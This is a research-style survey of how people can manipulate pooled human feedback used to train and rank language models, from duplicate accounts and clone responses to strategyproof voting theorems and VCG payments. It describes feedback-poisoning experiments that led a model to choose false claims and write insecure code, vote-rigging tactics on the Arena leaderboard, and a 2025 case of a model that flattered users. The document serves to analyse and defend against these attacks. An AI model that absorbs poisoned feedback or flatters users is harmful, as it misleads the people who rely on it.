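In *On voting rules satisfying false-name-proofness and participation*, Bonifacio and Fioravanti (2025) give a short proof that explains why so few remedies work. They require that a voter never gain by casting the same vote twice and never lose by voting. Suppose a second voter joins with exactly the same preferences as the first. Under the first condition, the result cannot get better for them, and under the second, it cannot get worse. If voters are never indifferent between two options, the result must stay the same. So a non-random rule that meets both conditions can take into account which preferences exist, but not how many people hold them. A weighted sum counts people by design, so it cannot meet both conditions.

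Randomizing the voting rule helps very little. Conitzer's *Anonymity-Proof Voting Rules* identifies every rule that treats all options alike, never leaves people worse off for voting and never lets them gain from casting extra votes, even when those votes differ from the original. Each of these rules either picks an option at random or draws two at random. If every voter prefers the same one of the two drawn, that option wins, and otherwise a coin flip decides. So if there are only two options and a hundred voters prefer one while a single voter prefers the other, each option wins half the time.

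Better voting rules are possible if extra votes cost something. Wagman and Conitzer (2008), in *Optimal False-Name-Proof Voting Rules with Costly Voting*, suppose that each vote after the first costs c, measured as a share of what the voter gains from winning. Under the best rule for two options, the leader's chance of winning is one half plus c times its lead in votes, up to a maximum of 100%. A unanimous choice wins outright. An extra vote never raises a voter's chance of winning by more than it costs. If c is 0.15, a vote of five to two gives the leader a 95% chance, and a lead of four or more guarantees a win. In a large electorate the lead is usually much larger, so the rule almost always picks the majority's choice.

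But this works only against people who cheat alone. If the vote is tied at two all and both supporters of A cast an extra vote, A's chance of winning rises by 0.30. Both supporters benefit from the full increase, at a cost of only 0.15 each. Wagman and Conitzer also found the best rule that resists such coalitions. When c is 0.1 and each voter has between a one-third and a two-thirds chance of preferring A, that rule picks the minority's choice at least 40% of the time as the electorate grows. A group that shares preferences about a model is already a coalition of this kind, and the more it has at stake, the smaller the cost of an account is by comparison.

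### Agents that speak for people

In a written discussion, a participant can gain influence by saying more. In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, Anthis and colleagues tested this with AI agents that represent people in debates about AI policy. In the part of the study with human participants, 746 Americans each went through three procedures in random order. In one, they debated with four AI agents. In another, an agent interviewed them and then debated on their behalf. In the third, a single AI interviewed them and wrote the policy, also drawing on four mock interviews. Each procedure ended with a budget divided among four priorities, such as limits on government surveillance or consent for the use of personal data. Participants rated their satisfaction at 7.6 out of 10 for speaking themselves, 6.9 for having an agent debate for them and 6.1 for the single AI.

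The finding that wordier and less cooperative agents have more influence comes from a separate experiment of 5,947 debates in which the people were simulated too. Each simulated person told its agent how long its messages should be, from about 5 to 100 words, and how cooperative to be, on a scale from 1 to 10. The experiment set these instructions at random and measured influence by how closely the final budget matched the one the person wanted. Agents that spoke later in a round also had more influence, as did those that ran on Claude Opus 5 instead of one of the four other models.

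Every agent sent exactly one message per round, yet their influence differed. Agents gained influence by stating their person's preferred budget in numbers, but gained less when told to exaggerate those numbers. The experiment does not show what happens when everyone demands a wordy, stubborn agent, because each agent's instructions were set independently. In the part with human participants, people with less cooperative agents liked being represented more, relative to speaking for themselves, so users may well ask for such agents. Four in five participants were moderately or extremely worried that people could manipulate the system.

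### Copies of responses

A manipulator can also gain influence by adding responses instead of voters, because the result depends on which responses labelers compare. Pooled RLHF ranks responses by their average win rate against the others in the dataset, so adding a near-copy of one response changes every response's average.

Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, define a property that would prevent this. A training method is robust to approximate clones if adding a near-copy of an existing response barely changes the rewards. Formally, for any tolerance δ > 0, there is a distance ε > 0 such that adding a response within ε of an existing one changes no existing reward by more than δ, and gives the copy a reward within δ of the original's. The distance could be measured between the responses' embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent their meaning.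 The definition assumes that the win rates in the data match those in the whole population, which rules out changes due to chance.

Standard RLHF fails this test even when the copy is exact. In the paper's example, 40% of labelers prefer a to b to c, 30% prefer c to a to b, and 30% prefer b to c to a. With occasional labeling mistakes included, a beats b 64% of the time, b beats c 64% of the time, and c beats a 55% of the time. Response a has the highest average win rate, at 54%, and b is second at 50%. If a copy of c is added, b usually beats it, but response a usually loses to it. The averages become 51% for a and 55% for b, so b now gets the highest reward.

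The labelers who like b best would therefore gain from adding a copy of c, their second choice. Copying b would backfire, since a usually beats b and would rise to 58%. Unlike a group that inflates its headcount, a group that adds copies has to know how the responses fare against each other. It also needs a way to add material. Labelers who only judge what they are shown can't do this, but participants in Anthropic's public-input exercise could submit their own statements, and the team had to remove duplicates.

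Procaccia and colleagues' remedy is to weight each response by the share of the space of possible responses that lies closer to it than to any other response in the dataset. A comparison then counts in proportion to the product of its two responses' weights. They illustrate this with a square with sides of length 1, in which each point is a possible response. If the dataset contains three of the corners, their weights are 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. Adding a fourth response at a distance of 0.1 from one of the corners weighted 0.375 gives that corner and its near-copy a combined weight of 0.42. The change is smaller when the copy is closer, and Procaccia and colleagues prove that the method is robust to approximate clones as long as labelers value similar responses similarly.

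They also tried it on descriptions of Paris, using a language model both to write the descriptions and to stand in for three types of labeler. Under standard training, descriptions focused on romance initially got the highest average reward, but descriptions about art overtook them once the researchers added near-copies to the data. The weighted version's results barely changed. The proof assumes many comparisons between every pair of responses, but in practice labelers often see a new response only once. The developer also has to choose how to measure distance and decide what counts as a possible response.

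A thousand identical reports may come from one person with a thousand accounts or from a thousand people who agree, and in the second case they deserve a thousand times the weight. Letting near-identical reports share one weight would give both cases the same weight. *Clone-Robust Weights in Metric Spaces* (Berriaud, 2025) develops weights of this kind for any collection of items with a measure of distance between them.

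Bara (2026), in *Epistemic Sybil Resistance*, similarly proves that, in general, no method using only reports of evidence can tell repetition of one source from independent confirmation. In an experiment with language-model agents, Bara tested a filter that grouped similar reports together. Changing how the reports were written changed the number of groups by 1.4 on average, while a fourfold change in the number of real sources changed it by only 0.04. Someone submitting fake preference reports could also vary the wording or scores in each one. To count people correctly, a developer needs some information about who they are.

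### What the remedies give up

The simplest defence against inflated headcounts is to fix the weights before any reports arrive, using payroll figures or a census. A group then gains nothing by claiming more members, and if its total weight is fixed, duplicate accounts don't increase it. But someone has to decide what the groups are and how much each one counts, and people may try to join a group with more weight per member. Fixed weights also leave less room for intensity of feeling, because a small group with a great deal at stake, like the students in Siththaranjan and colleagues' example who need to hear about the Pell Grant, cannot get extra weight by turning out in greater numbers.

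Checking identities stops duplicate accounts directly, but users lose their anonymity. Conitzer and Yokoo warn that demanding something like a social security number would drive most users away from an online service. Weaker barriers drive away fewer users but also stop fewer duplicates. A CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to be easy for people and hard for programs, doesn't stop someone from opening a handful of accounts by hand. Another method uses social network connections to exclude clusters of accounts that are linked to the rest of the network through only a few people, but this also shuts out real people with few connections.

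*Limited Verification of Identities to Induce False-Name-Proofness* (Conitzer, 2007) shows that for some rules, checking the identities of a fraction of the voters is enough. If A beats B by 60 votes to 40, the organiser asks 41 of A's voters for identification. If all 41 are different people, A has won, and the organiser doesn't need to check B's voters. If some do not respond, the organiser removes their votes and starts again.

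Checking only some accounts saves little work when the rule is a weighted sum. The organiser must check at least two accounts in every set that could belong to one person who benefits from having them. Under a weighted sum, any two accounts with the same preferences form such a set, so the organiser has to check every account whose preferences match another's. Even checking every account cannot stop a group from recruiting real people to report the preferences it wants.

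Capping each person's contribution prevents the most prolific labelers from dominating. The developer can limit the number of labels per person, or divide each person's weight among their answers. For debates between agents, Anthis and colleagues suggest a speaking budget, such as ten messages to use at any point, but have not tested it. The messages would also need a length limit, given how much the wordier agents gained. Discarding labels wastes data, and people who care or know more lose the chance to contribute more. A cap per account also fails if one person can easily open many accounts, so the developer still needs identity checks.

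If the developer invites participants by drawing names at random from a reliable list of the population, a group's expected share of the seats equals its share of the population, and fake accounts get no seats because they are not on the list. A lottery among people who signed up online lacks this protection, because someone with ten accounts has ten chances of being drawn.

The drawback of random selection is that it turns away most people who want a say, including those who know the most about a topic, and may miss small groups altogether. If one person in a thousand belongs to some minority, a random sample of 1,002 people, the size of Anthropic's exercise, has a 37% chance of including none of them. Those who are selected can still exaggerate their preferences, and each of them has more influence over the result in a small sample than in a large one.

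## Has this kind of steering been seen in practice?

There is no publicly documented case of an organised group lying about its preferences to influence an AI company's training data, or to sway a public-input exercise such as Anthropic's or OpenAI's. Pranksters did corrupt a real chatbot, but it learned differently from current models. Researchers have also simulated dishonest votes on a leaderboard that uses the same statistics as RLHF, and trained small models on dishonest ratings.

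### Tay

Microsoft took Tay, its Twitter chatbot, offline within a day of releasing it on 23 March 2016. The company blamed a coordinated attack by a subset of users. Those users sent many extreme messages, which amounts to both exaggerating a preference and inflating the number of people who seem to hold it. They also got Tay to repeat sentences on request, so some of its worst posts involved no learning.

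Tay learned while it talked to people, from text they had written. In RLHF, labelers usually choose between responses that a model has already produced. The developer can filter those choices before training on them, limit their effect with a KL penalty, and test the new model before releasing it. A crowd repeating the prank today would have to get its feedback past these checks, and might wait months to find out whether it had worked. But Tay shows that strangers will coordinate to distort a model even when they gain nothing but amusement.

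### Votes on a public leaderboard

Most of the recent research concerns Arena, a website that ranks language models by public vote. Arena, long known as Chatbot Arena, began in 2023 as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley. Visitors vote as they do on compar:IA, without knowing which models they are comparing. Arena then fits Bradley–Terry scores to the pooled votes, much as RLHF fits a reward model to pooled comparisons, but it scores whole models instead of single responses. As with the Borda count, a voter can therefore help a favourite by voting for a weak model over the favourite's close rival.

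*Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (Huang, Nasr and colleagues, 2025) estimated how many dishonest votes it would take to change the top of the ranking. The researchers ran simulations on past votes and did not test this on the live site. The model in second place needed 696 extra votes to reach first, about 3.5% of the number it already had. The model in fifth place needed 3,127. A dishonest voter has to work out which model wrote which response, and the researchers could usually do this with more than 95% accuracy. The main obstacle is time, because most pairs don't include the model the voter wants to promote. Casting those 696 votes would take about 45,000 prompts.

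A voter can avoid this waste by also voting dishonestly on pairs that don't include the favourite. Because Arena fits all the scores together, a vote between two other models slightly changes every model's score. Min, Pang and colleagues (2025) simulated this in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, using about 1.7 million past votes for 129 models. A few hundred dishonest votes, less than 0.06% of the total, could improve a model's rank. In a longer simulation with about 27,000 new votes, a small Microsoft model rose 15 places when the new votes were dishonest, compared with one place when they were ordinary.

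Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues ran similar simulations in *Leaderboard Hacking* (2026), using about 100,000 real votes for 55 models. Many models could gain two or three places if dishonest votes made up less than 2% of the total. With about 10%, the largest gain was 20 places. The number of dishonest votes needed grew roughly in proportion to the dataset. Arena's main text leaderboard has more than 5 million votes, so 2% of them would be about 100,000.

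Fleisig and colleagues also tested tactics that need no false votes. Adding up to ten copies of a well-chosen competitor raised some models by as many as 15 places, for the same reason that near-copies of a response can distort a reward model. A voter can also keep asking questions that suit their favourite model and then vote honestly. One model rose from 33rd to 18th when the researchers added comparisons in Hungarian, its best language. Whoever assigns questions to labelers can steer the result in the same way.

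A few votes can change a model's rank substantially while hardly changing how often people prefer it. On Arena's scale, a model 50 points behind another still beats it 43% of the time, and several other models may have scores in between. A small gain can move a model past all of them. Fleisig and colleagues found that models just below a cluster of similar scores were among the easiest to move in the rankings.

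A few votes can change a ranking even when all of them are honest. According to The Decoder's *Popular LLM ranking platforms are statistically fragile, new study warns*, removing 0.003% of user ratings was enough to change which model came first. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* (2025) found similar fragility in rankings for vision, web design and search. A model trained with a KL penalty changes more gradually, because swapping the order of two responses with nearly equal rewards hardly changes how often the model gives each. The leaderboard results therefore show that dishonest votes can shift Bradley–Terry scores, but the number of places gained is a poor guide to how far the same votes would move a trained model.

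Votes on Arena can also affect training. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found that training on Arena data raises a model's win rate on a test that resembles Arena, which gives developers a reason to train on that data.

It is less clear whether anyone has rigged the live ranking. Arena's operators said in the paper by Huang, Nasr and colleagues that they knew of no attempts. But people outside the AI industry can also profit from the result. Mousterou (2025) described a betting market on which model would lead the leaderboard at the end of January 2025. One anonymous forum user claimed to have rigged votes and made money from such bets. The operators replied that their filters catch votes of this kind, but did not say whether they had caught these. Singh and colleagues have also accused large developers of privately testing several versions of a model on Arena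 and reporting only the best, although people dispute how much this matters. That would game the ranking without misreporting anyone's preferences.

The best evidence that real people will vote this way comes from politics. Kiribati, a Pacific island country, uses the Borda count for some elections, and Fleisig and colleagues cite research showing that people there have voted dishonestly and nominated extra candidates, with some success. Nauru uses a variant that gives a voter's first choice 1 point, the second 1/2, the third 1/3 and so on, and the same tactics seem far less effective there. When Fleisig and colleagues tried a similar weighting on the Arena votes, the largest gain from adding copies fell from 15 places to 8, but the average gain rose slightly, from 2.74 to 2.81.

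### Ratings from ordinary users

Many chatbots let users mark a response as good or bad, and developers periodically train on some of these ratings. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) tested whether a hostile user could use such ratings to change a model, in a controlled setting with no deployed system. The hypothetical attacker could write prompts and rate responses, but could not write the responses or access the training data directly. In the main experiments, they trained Zephyr-7B, a small open model, on 2,000 rated responses, with 10% of the ratings from the attacker and the rest from a public dataset.

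In one experiment, the attacker tried to make the model present an invented animal as real. Given a choice between a true statement and a false one, the model picked the false one 5% of the time before the attack and 51% or 65% of the time afterwards, depending on how the attacker worded the prompts. For false financial news, the rate rose from 34% to 81%. The model's score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning barely changed, so a developer who looked only at that score would have missed the problem.

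The false claims were much harder to instill when the model had to answer in its own words. The same amount of hostile feedback was not enough to make the model repeat them. Even with 10,000 ratings, half of them hostile, the false content appeared in only 16% of answers. Insecure code was an exception. With 10% hostile ratings, 60% of the model's programs contained the security flaw the attacker wanted. Hillel and colleagues suggest that it is easier to make a model do more of something it can already do than to replace information it has learned. A common alternative training method produced a much smaller shift in the multiple-choice test, of about 11%.

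In the financial news experiment, 100 hostile ratings led the model to choose the false answer 73% of the time, even when mixed with 10,000 ordinary ratings. The number of hostile ratings mattered more than their share. Hillel and colleagues suggest that the ordinary ratings did not counteract the hostile ones because they had little to do with the attacker's subject. If so, a model is easier to steer on obscure topics than on contested ones. When two political factions both rate answers about immigration, for example, their ratings counteract each other. The theory is about such conflicts, but the experiment did not include one.

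The hostile ratings also may not have been misreports. A user who wants a model to spread a false story is telling the truth about what she wants it to say. Her rating is false only as a judgment of quality, which is how the developer interprets it. A strategyproof rule would not stop her, just as it would not stop an honest saboteur. Sun and colleagues' experiments with Llama 2 fit the theory better, because one group submits a false reward model to gain at another's expense, but their groups were simulated too.

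In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, because it flattered users too much. The company later said that a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings may have been partly to blame. Honest ratings could have had this effect without an organised campaign, since people tend to approve of answers that agree with them.

### Honest feedback that pulls models apart

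*Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback* (Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues, 2026) argues that honest ratings could also push competing models in different political directions. It draws on an earlier experiment with 1,884 Americans, in which Republicans were more likely than Democrats to choose Grok, from Elon Musk's xAI, and Democrats were more likely to choose Claude. If each developer trains on its own users' ratings, each model may drift towards its users' politics, attract more people who share them and drift further.

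The researchers tested whether feedback from different audiences would make two identical models answer differently. They trained one copy on simulated feedback from an audience of 90% Democrats and 10% Republicans, and the other on feedback from the reverse mix, using survey data to decide what each party's supporters would prefer. They then gave both copies 160 new questions on which the parties differ widely. The two copies chose different answers 41% of the time for Qwen2.5-1.5B, 21% for GPT-OSS-20B and 12% for Mistral-7B. Some of these differences may come from chance variation in training. But in all fifteen runs, the copy with mostly Democratic feedback gave answers that were, on average, more popular with Democrats. When the team trained two models less intensively, the copies differed on only 3% to 4% of questions.

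The simulated users answer honestly, so this is not misreporting. The models move apart because different people rate them, so a strategyproof rule would not prevent it.

However, the simulated feedback is more uniform than real feedback would be. Every simulated Democrat prefers the available answer that is most popular among Democrats, even if many real Democrats disagree. A real group would have to exaggerate its agreement to give such uniform feedback. Törnberg and colleagues also chose the 90/10 split as a stress test, and say it does not measure how far deployed models are drifting.

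In a smaller experiment, training both copies on feedback from the whole population reduced their disagreement from 32% to 4%. But pooling feedback means that people with opposing preferences again train the same model, and each side may gain by exaggerating. When each group has its own model, most of the people rating it already agree, so they have less reason to lie.

### How common is misreporting likely to be?

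The lack of documented cases is only weak evidence that misreporting is rare, because misreporting would be hard to detect. Törnberg and colleagues point out that AI companies disclose little about how they use feedback. Even the companies cannot easily tell exaggeration from strong feeling.

Still, this kind of steering has probably been rare so far. In Anthropic's public-input exercise, a typical participant supplied about a thousandth of the votes, so one person who lied would probably not notice any difference in the finished model. Fifty people acting together would have had about 5% of the votes, but the organisers recruited the participants, so a faction could not simply send its members.

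A paid labeler may have a larger share of the influence but also has more to lose, because the developer can compare each labeler's answers with other people's and stop hiring anyone whose answers look suspicious.

Outsiders also don't know which ratings a developer will use, how it will filter them or when it will train on them. Leaderboards give dishonest voters much more feedback than people rating a chatbot's answers get. compar:IA, for example, updates its public Bradley–Terry ranking every week, so they can see what works. People who dislike a model's answers also have easier options than trying to retrain it, such as switching to another model or telling this one how they want it to respond.

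Some of these obstacles are getting weaker. Termignon and colleagues expected more than 1.5 million students to use compar:IA in 2026 through a national digital skills programme, and the site is expanding into other languages. Some people already train models on its votes. If 250 people voted 20 times each, they would cast 5,000 votes, about 2% of the number the site had gathered by February 2026.

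With automated accounts, even fewer people could supply those votes. By early 2025 Arena had bot protection and limits on how fast people could vote, and was adding logins and CAPTCHAs. But a language model can now write varied prompts and compare the responses before voting, which makes a fake account harder to tell from a real visitor.

The financial stakes are rising too. *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026) reported that every major AI lab used Arena and that its paid evaluation service had reached $100 million in annualised revenue. Investors valued the company at $1.7 billion in January 2026 and $3.1 billion in October, according to IT之家's *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026). The paid service uses visitors' feedback to give developers detailed analyses of how their models perform. False votes could therefore influence what developers change, as well as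 how the public ranks their models.

Organised misreporting is most likely to appear first on open platforms like these, where anyone can vote, the results are public and money depends on them. It is less likely among paid labelers and invited panels, at least while each person has little influence and developers control who takes part.

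## Can any training rule make honesty optimal for everyone at no cost?

A developer who expects misreports could look for a strategyproof training rule, meaning one under which lying never helps. In the 1970s, economists and philosophers worked out the limits of such rules for voting, and their results carry over to training. If people may have any preferences and no money changes hands, a strategyproof rule has to ignore most of what most people report.

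### The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem

Suppose eleven labelers each rank three responses, A, B and C, and the developer wants a single winner. A simple rule picks the response with the most first places and settles ties alphabetically. Five labelers put A first, five put B first, and one ranks C first, B second and A third. A wins on the tie-break, but the last labeler can make B win by falsely ranking B first.

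The developer could remove this temptation by dropping the response with the fewest first places and then comparing the other two on the same rankings. C's supporter no longer needs to lie, because her ranking counts for B once C is dropped. But a different lie can now help. Suppose five labelers rank the responses A, B, C, three rank them B, A, C, and three rank them C, B, A. B and C tie for the fewest first places, the tie-break removes C, and B beats A by six to five. If one of A's supporters puts C first instead, B is dropped, and A beats C by seven to four.

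The philosopher Allan Gibbard and the economist Mark Satterthwaite independently proved, in 1973 and 1975, a limit on rules that use people's rankings to pick exactly one winner without chance. If people may hold any ranking and at least three options can win, the only strategyproof rules, meaning those under which nobody can gain by lying about their ranking, are dictatorships, in which the same person always gets her favourite among the possible winners. If only two options can win, majority vote is also strategyproof.

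With two voters, each voter's menu is the set of results she could bring about by changing her own ranking while the other's stays fixed. Wojtowicz and colleagues explain that a rule is strategyproof exactly when each person's menu depends only on the others' reports and the rule always gives her her favorite result from it.

Suppose voter 1 ranks the options A, C, B, and voter 2's menu contains A and B but not C. If voter 2 ranks them C, B, A, the rule has to give her B, the option she likes best on her menu. Voter 1 prefers C to B, and he can get C by pretending to rank it first, because a strategyproof rule that can elect C at all must elect it when every voter ranks it first. A strategyproof rule can't reward this lie, so voter 2's menu must contain either every possible winner, in which case she gets her favourite, or only voter 1's favourite, in which case he gets his. Similar arguments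 cover the other rankings and show that the same voter must always get their favourite.

The theorem applies to common ways of training reward models when the developer uses the reward model to pick a single best response. According to *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026), many prominent developers reduce the labels on each pair of responses to a majority verdict before fitting the reward model. The fitted model then ranks responses by how many of these pairwise votes they win, a method voting theorists call the Copeland rule. Any response can come top and no single labeler always decides the winner, so with three or more responses some labeler can sometimes gain by lying.

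Having the rule produce a full ranking instead of one winner does not help much. *The Impossibility of Strategyproof Rank Aggregation* (2026) considers rules that treat all voters alike and rank one option above another whenever every voter does. None of these rules is strategyproof if there are at least five options and an even number of voters, or four options and a number of voters divisible by four. The proof settles two small cases by computer search and extends them to larger ones by induction.

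### Rules that use chance

A trained model usually picks its responses at random, so a theorem about rules without chance does not fully answer the question. Later in the 1970s, Gibbard extended his result to rules that use chance. He assumed that there are finitely many options, that people may value them in any way, and that each person tries to maximize their average benefit. Under these assumptions, a strategyproof rule must be a lottery, with odds fixed in advance, over rules in which a single person's report decides the result and rules in which only two options can ever win.

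For example, a developer could roll a die. On a 1 to 4, the developer draws one labeler at random and uses her favourite response. On a 5 or 6, it draws two responses at random and holds a majority vote between them. Honesty is best for everyone because nobody's report affects the die or the draws.

Gibbard's theorem covers any process, with or without ballots, in which several people act and their actions determine the probability of each outcome. Fickinger and colleagues applied it to machines that learn a task by watching people perform it. Their task has finitely many situations and actions and a fixed number of steps, so there are finitely many ways to carry it out. Each person gives one demonstration, and the machine turns all of them into probabilities for its own behaviour. If everyone has a best demonstration that does not depend on what the others do, the machine must be using the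 kind of lottery Gibbard described. Fickinger and colleagues conclude that no acceptable way of learning from several people gives everyone such a demonstration.

The theorem applies only to "versatile" reports, meaning those that remain a person's best choice when her preferences change slightly. A ranking is versatile because small changes in how strongly she feels usually leave the order the same. The theorem may not cover a rule that asks for the exact strength of her preferences and reacts to every small difference. Wojtowicz and colleagues note that nobody has yet fully described the strategyproof rules for people who maximise their average benefit, even with finitely many options.

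The main drawback of letting one person choose is that the rule can miss a good compromise. Fickinger and colleagues give an example with two people and three actions. One person values the actions at 0.6, 0.4 and 0, and the other values them at 0, 0.4 and 0.6. The middle action has the highest total value, 0.8, but either person would choose their own favourite, which has a total of only 0.6.

### How much welfare strategyproofness can cost

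Kleine Buening and colleagues recast a training problem as a vote and prove that this loss can be much larger. With k labelers, a strategyproof training rule can achieve as little as 1/k of the social welfare that the best model would produce.

It starts from an election in which k voters rank m options. The matching training problem has one prompt, with a response for each option and a labeler for each voter. Each response has a feature that no other response has, so a labeler can value the responses in any way. A labeler's favourite is worth 1 to her and her second choice is worth 1 − δ, where δ is tiny. A response she ranks in any lower place j is worth δ(m − j), which is close to zero. With four responses and δ = 0.01, the values are 1, 0.99, 0.01 and 0.

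We can turn the training rule into a voting rule by running it on this problem and treating the response it picks as the winner of the election. Anyone who could gain by lying in the election could gain by telling the same lie in training, so if the training rule is strategyproof, the voting rule is too. By the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, a strategyproof voting rule that does not use chance either has a dictator or has at most two options that can ever win.

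A dictatorship can do badly when the dictator's favourite response is everyone else's last choice and her second choice is everyone else's favourite. Suppose her favourite is worth 1 to her and 0 to each of the others, while her second choice is worth 0.99 to her and 1 to each of the others. The rule picks her favourite. With two labelers, it achieves a total value of 1 out of a possible 1.99, or about half. With ten, it achieves 1 out of 9.99, or about a tenth, because the dictator gains 0.01 while the other nine each lose 1. As the dictator's gain δ (0.01 here) shrinks to 0, the share achieved with k labelers approaches 1/k, and the average loss per labeler approaches (k − 1)/k, which is 0.5 for two labelers and 0.9 for ten.

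A rule that lets only two responses ever win can fail badly even when all the labelers agree, because they may all rank the same two excluded responses first and second. Everyone then gets almost nothing, although one of the excluded responses is worth 1 to each of them. This case needs at least four responses.

Choosing the dictator by lottery would help in the first of these examples, because nine of the ten labelers would pick the response that is best overall. Kleine Buening and colleagues therefore build a different case for rules that use chance. Each labeler has a private favourite worth 1 to her and almost nothing to anyone else, and they all share a second choice worth 0.99 to each. With ten labelers, the shared second choice has a total value of 9.9, but a lottery over dictators never picks it and yields a total of only about 1. With two labelers, the lottery yields about 1 out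 of a possible 1.98.

A rule limited to two outcomes could still pick the compromise if it is one of the two. To make this unlikely, the proof includes many responses that could serve as the compromise. Each two-outcome rule can pick at most two of them, so if there are 400, at least one has no more than a 0.5% chance of winning through such rules. The proof uses that one as the compromise.

The proof has a gap because it treats every one-person rule as one that picks that person's favourite, but Gibbard's theorem allows others. For instance, the developer could pick a labeler at random, ask her to name two responses and flip a coin between them. Honesty would still be her best strategy, and the model would give the compromise half the time, for a total of about 5.5 with ten labelers.

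A small change to the example restores the bound for this rule. If each labeler has two private favourites and ranks the compromise third, the coin flip never picks the compromise and the total falls back to about 1. More generally, a strategyproof one-person rule that treats all responses alike cannot give a response better odds than one the person ranks higher, since she would then gain by swapping the two in her report. A compromise that everyone ranks hundredth therefore has at most a 1% chance under such a rule. Rules that favour particular responses do no better in the worst case, because the compromise could be a response they disfavour.

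In the abstract of the March 2025 version, Kleine Buening and colleagues wrote that any strategyproof method must perform k times worse than the best model. They qualified this with "in the worst case" in the version published later that year at NeurIPS, a major machine-learning conference.

### How much the bound matters in practice

A strategyproof rule often does much better than the worst case of 1/k of the best total. If everyone has the same favourite, a dictatorship loses nothing. In the earlier example with two groups and a compromise answer B, a dictator from group 1 picks A. For one member of each group, A is worth a combined 1.2 and B a combined 1.4, so the dictatorship achieves 86% of the best total, compared with 50% in the worst case.

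The bound also compares a strategyproof rule with the ideal model that someone who knew everyone's true preferences would choose. A developer whose rule rewards lying may not get that model either, since a single liar can destroy almost all of the total benefit. The practical question is therefore whether a strategyproof rule does better than an ordinary rule under which people lie.

A rule that makes honesty optimal can leave the groups worse off than lying does. In this example, if the developer picks one of the two groups at random and gives that group its favourite outcome, each member gets 0.6 on average. Under the ordinary rule, each member gets 0.691 once both groups have settled on their best lies.

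Collecting more data does not weaken the bound, because the loss remains even if the developer learns every reported preference perfectly. A dictatorship, for example, uses only the dictator's preferences, even when the developer knows everyone else's.

The theorems guarantee only that, for some combination of preferences and reports, someone could gain by lying. They do not predict how often people will find such lies.

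### Which assumptions a developer can drop

These results depend on several assumptions together, and giving up any one of them makes room for a remedy.

One assumption is that no money changes hands. If the developer can charge for influence, an outcome consists of a model and a bill for each group. Everyone prefers a smaller bill, so preferences over outcomes are no longer completely arbitrary, and the right charges can make honesty the best strategy. Kleine Buening and colleagues think payments are often impractical, and Fickinger and colleagues leave them out of their setting.

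Another assumption is that people may have any preferences. Suppose instead that the only question is how long answers should be, and that each labeler has an ideal length and likes an answer less the further it is from that length. Using the median of the reported ideals is then strategyproof. Someone who wants 400 words when the median is 150 doesn't change the median by asking for 1,000.

This escape is less reliable when several features matter. Taking the median of each feature separately works if people judge each one independently. But preferences often interact, as when someone wants a warm tone in long answers and a brisk one in short answers. The economists Kim Border and James Jordan studied people whose satisfaction falls with a weighted squared distance from their ideal point. They showed that if these preferences may include even slight interactions between features, every strategyproof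 rule that respects unanimous wishes is a dictatorship. Fickinger and colleagues reject restrictions on preferences for their setting, because real tasks often have several very different good solutions, with worse ones in between.

A developer can also accept a rule that is only approximately strategyproof, which helps most when many people take part and each has little influence. Under the ordinary rule with a KL penalty, a labeler with weight 1 and rewards between 0 and 1 can change the probability of any response by a factor of at most exp(2/λ). If λ is 100, she can't raise her benefit by more than about 2% by lying.

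Now suppose 10,000 such labelers each have a private favourite worth 1 and share a compromise worth 0.99. The weighted sum divided by λ is 99 for the compromise and about 0.01 for each private favourite. Unless the starting model almost never gives the compromise, the trained model gives it nearly every time. An exactly strategyproof rule could achieve as little as one ten-thousandth of the best total here, while a rule that allows a 2% gain from lying achieves almost all of it.

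The same approach is of little use with ten labelers, because with λ at 100 their preferences would barely change the starting model. It also protects much less against labelers who coordinate. If 500 labelers tell the same lie, they can shift the log odds between two responses 500 times as far as one could alone.

Finally, the theorems assume that people care only about what the model ends up doing, so a false report has no other consequences for the person who makes it. Fickinger and colleagues drop this assumption. They propose that people reveal their preferences through work whose results affect them directly, so anyone who misrepresents what she wants gets results she likes less from that work.

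## Can charging groups for their influence make honesty pay?

A provider can get around the impossibility theorems by charging groups more when their reports do more harm to everyone else, so that exaggerating can cost a group money. The standard way to set these charges is the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) mechanism, in which each participant pays for the loss its presence causes the others. William Vickrey, Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves developed it in separate papers between 1961 and 1973.

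Suppose three departments share a chatbot that can give either short or long answers. Short answers are worth $30 more than long ones to sales. Long answers are worth $20 more than short ones to legal and $5 more to research. Short answers win by $30 to $25. Without sales, long answers would have won, so sales pays the $25 that its presence costs the other two departments. Legal and research pay nothing, because short answers would still have won if either had been absent.

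Sales can't lower its bill by claiming to care less, because the $25 comes from what the other departments reported. If it claimed less than $25, it would lose the short answers. If legal claims $40, long answers win, but legal then owes $25 (the $30 sales loses minus the $5 research gains) for a result worth only $20 to it. By contrast, if winners paid whatever they had claimed, sales would have a reason to claim $26 instead of $30.

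### The bill for a jointly trained model

A jointly trained model adds a complication, because its training objective includes a KL penalty that is not a loss to any group. Sun and colleagues deal with this by counting the penalty together with the other groups' benefits. Write

W₋ᵢ(π) = Σⱼ≠ᵢ wⱼ · (average of rⱼ under π) − λ · KL(π, π₀)

for the training objective with group i's benefit left out. Let π be the model that everyone's reports produce, and π₋ᵢ the model that training would produce without group i. Group i pays

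W₋ᵢ(π₋ᵢ) − W₋ᵢ(π)

which economists call an affine maximizer payment. It is never negative, because π₋ᵢ is the model that makes W₋ᵢ as large as possible.

The proof that honesty is optimal takes only a few lines. Group i's net gain is its true benefit minus its payment:

wᵢ · (average of rᵢ under π) + W₋ᵢ(π) − W₋ᵢ(π₋ᵢ)

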